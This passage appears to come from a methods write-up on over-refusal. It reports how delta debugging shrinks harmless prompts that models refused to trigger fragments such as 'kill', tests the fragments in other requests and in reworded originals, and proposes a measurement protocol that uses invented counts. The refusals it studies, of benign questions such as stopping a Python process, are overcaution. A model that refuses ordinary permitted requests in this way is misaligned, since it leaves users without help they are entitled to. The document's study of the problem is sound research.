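For example, a question about writing a misleading email for a security training exercise shrank to "create misleading", and a question about harmless pranks shrank to "convincing hoaxes". GPT-4o then used both fragments to write a request for ways to deceive the audience at a magic show, and the model refused it.

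Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B and Gemma 3 1B. To make the search more stable, they used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. They averaged results over five runs. A small classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not, and its labels matched the majority vote of three human experts on 394 of 400 responses.

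Greedy decoding does not remove all variation. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. With greedy decoding, between 5% and 12% of the requests received different labels across five runs. Some of these changes came from the language model that judged the responses.

Every fragment had caused a refusal by itself, because the search kept only such fragments. In natural requests, a single fragment often failed to do so. Zhou and colleagues report these results for Qwen3-30B:

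| Fragments in each request | Requests written | Requests kept | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,170 | 352 | 29.55% |
| 2 | 3,660 | 984 | 37.91% |
| 3 | 5,960 | 694 | 31.12% |

The model refused about 104 of the 352 requests with one fragment. Its refusal rate was lower with three fragments than with two, but this doesn't mean that a third fragment made it more willing to answer. The raters discarded 88% of the three-fragment requests, compared with 70% of the one-fragment requests, so the three-fragment requests they kept may have been unusually mild.

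The 30% figure probably overstates how often a single fragment causes refusals in everyday use, because Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the requests look sensitive and then discarded the most obviously safe ones. They also didn't include matched requests with the fragment replaced, so some of the refusals may have had other causes. However, GPT-4o could separate or reorder a fragment's words, which may have weakened some fragments and lowered the figure.

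### Rewording only the fragment

Zhou and colleagues also reworded only the fragment within each refused prompt. For example, "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" was reduced to "kill", and the model answered the full question when they replaced "kill" with "terminate".

Across the six models, rewording the fragment ended an average of 52% of the refusals on OR-Bench and 86% on XSTest, two collections of harmless prompts that look risky. Results for single models ranged from 40% to 62% on OR-Bench and from 72% to 100% on XSTest. Rewriting the whole prompt ended 64% of the refusals on OR-Bench and 83% on XSTest. OR-Bench prompts average about 18 words and XSTest prompts about eight, so OR-Bench prompts had more room for other triggers. In Aider, a coding assistant that Zhou and colleagues ran with GPT-5 mini, rewording the fragment ended 121 of 191 refusals.

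These results do not show how often rewording some other part of the prompt would have worked. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) include that control in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They tested eight small and medium-sized open models on harmless OR-Bench prompts that the models refused. In each prompt, they replaced one word with a synonym and sampled ten answers. Replacing the word that their method had identified as important lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rates by at most 2 points, which was indistinguishable from no change.

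Zhang and colleagues found the important words from the models' internal states, not by delta debugging, so their figures don't measure how good DDOR's fragments are. But the figures do make it unlikely that an arbitrary small change of wording would have worked as well.

### What a fragment that suffices only in isolation explains

Embedding a fragment in other requests tests whether it is enough to cause refusals there, whereas rewording it in the original prompt tests whether that prompt's refusal depends on it. DDOR's results suggest that many fragments matter in the original prompt but are not enough elsewhere. In the terms used earlier, such a fragment is sufficient against a fixed baseline, where nothing surrounds it, but not over the inputs that occur.

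Deletion can produce such fragments because it removes reassuring words along with irrelevant ones. "Python process" shows that the user wants to stop a program, while "kill" alone indicates no harmless purpose. Putting words back can end the refusal, so the oracle is not monotone. A model may also decline "create misleading" partly because it isn't a complete request. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the full prompt and its fragment may trigger refusals through different mechanisms, which would be a case of slippage. They cite the rewording results as evidence that the fragments still matter, which is reasonable for the prompts where rewording worked.

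A fragment that looks harmless to people may still trigger a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies the harmless wording left in harmful training prompts after the explicitly harmful phrases are removed. It reports that the model's internal states for this wording are closer to its states for harmless requests it refuses than to its states for requests it accepts.

Combining the two tests gives four possible results for a fragment that causes refusals by itself:

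| Adding it to other requests | Rewording it in the original | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| refusals rise | refusals fall | the fragment matters here and elsewhere |
| little change | refusals fall | it matters together with the rest of this prompt |
| refusals rise | little change | it can cause refusals, but other parts of this prompt are also enough |
| little change | little change | there is no sign that it matters outside isolation |

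Even the last result doesn't prove that the model ignored the fragment in the original prompt, because other words could have compensated when the fragment changed.

### A protocol for one refused prompt

The question about the Python process can show how to combine these checks. The counts below are invented.

1. **Measure the original refusal rate.** Send the prompt 20 times in new conversations, with the settings that users have. Larsen found that when Llama 3.1 8B sampled its answers with the most randomness tested, one answer matched the prompt's usual label about 90% of the time, and three answers raised this to about 95%. Suppose the model refuses the question 18 times out of 20.

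2. **Minimise with repeated samples.** Accept a deletion only if the model refuses the shorter prompt in at least eight of ten samples. If its true refusal rate on a candidate is 50%, a single sample would accept the deletion half the time, but this rule would accept it only about 5% of the time. The search tests many candidates, so some may still pass by luck. Test the final fragment again with new samples.

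3. **Repeat with different starting orders.** Try deletions from the beginning of the prompt, from the end and in random order, without rearranging the words that remain. Record every distinct fragment and how often it appears. Suppose every search ends with "kill".

4. **Embed the fragment in natural requests.** Collect 20 harmless requests that contain "kill", such as "Will vinegar kill the weeds in my driveway?" For each one, make a copy with a neutral word, such as "remove". Requests written by people are preferable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that synthetic test inputs can contain hidden patterns that language models exploit, such as a preference for their own writing.

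5. **Edit the fragment in the original.** Write three versions that replace "kill" with "terminate", "stop" or "end". For comparison, write three that keep "kill" and change something else, such as "process" to "program". Someone who hasn't seen the model's answers should check that all six versions ask for the same thing.

6. **Report the rates with their matched controls.** Give the number of refusals for each test, including tests in which the fragment made no difference.

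| Test | Refusals with "kill" | Refusals without "kill" |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone, against "terminate" alone | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 20 other requests, ten samples each | 60 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Three edits of the original, 20 samples each | 53 of 60 | 6 of 60 |

In this example, replacing "kill" lowers the refusal rate for the original question from 88% to 10%, so the word explains most of the refusals of that question. In the other requests, the word raises the rate from 5% to 30%. "Kill" therefore does trigger refusals, but much less strongly than we would expect from the 20 refusals of the word alone.

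The 200 samples come from only 20 requests, so the uncertainty should reflect differences between requests as well as between samples. The refusal rate for each request also helps show how much the word's effect depends on context. It would depend heavily on context if the model refused six of the requests every time and never refused the other 14. If the model instead refused each request three times out of ten, the word would make refusals somewhat more likely everywhere.
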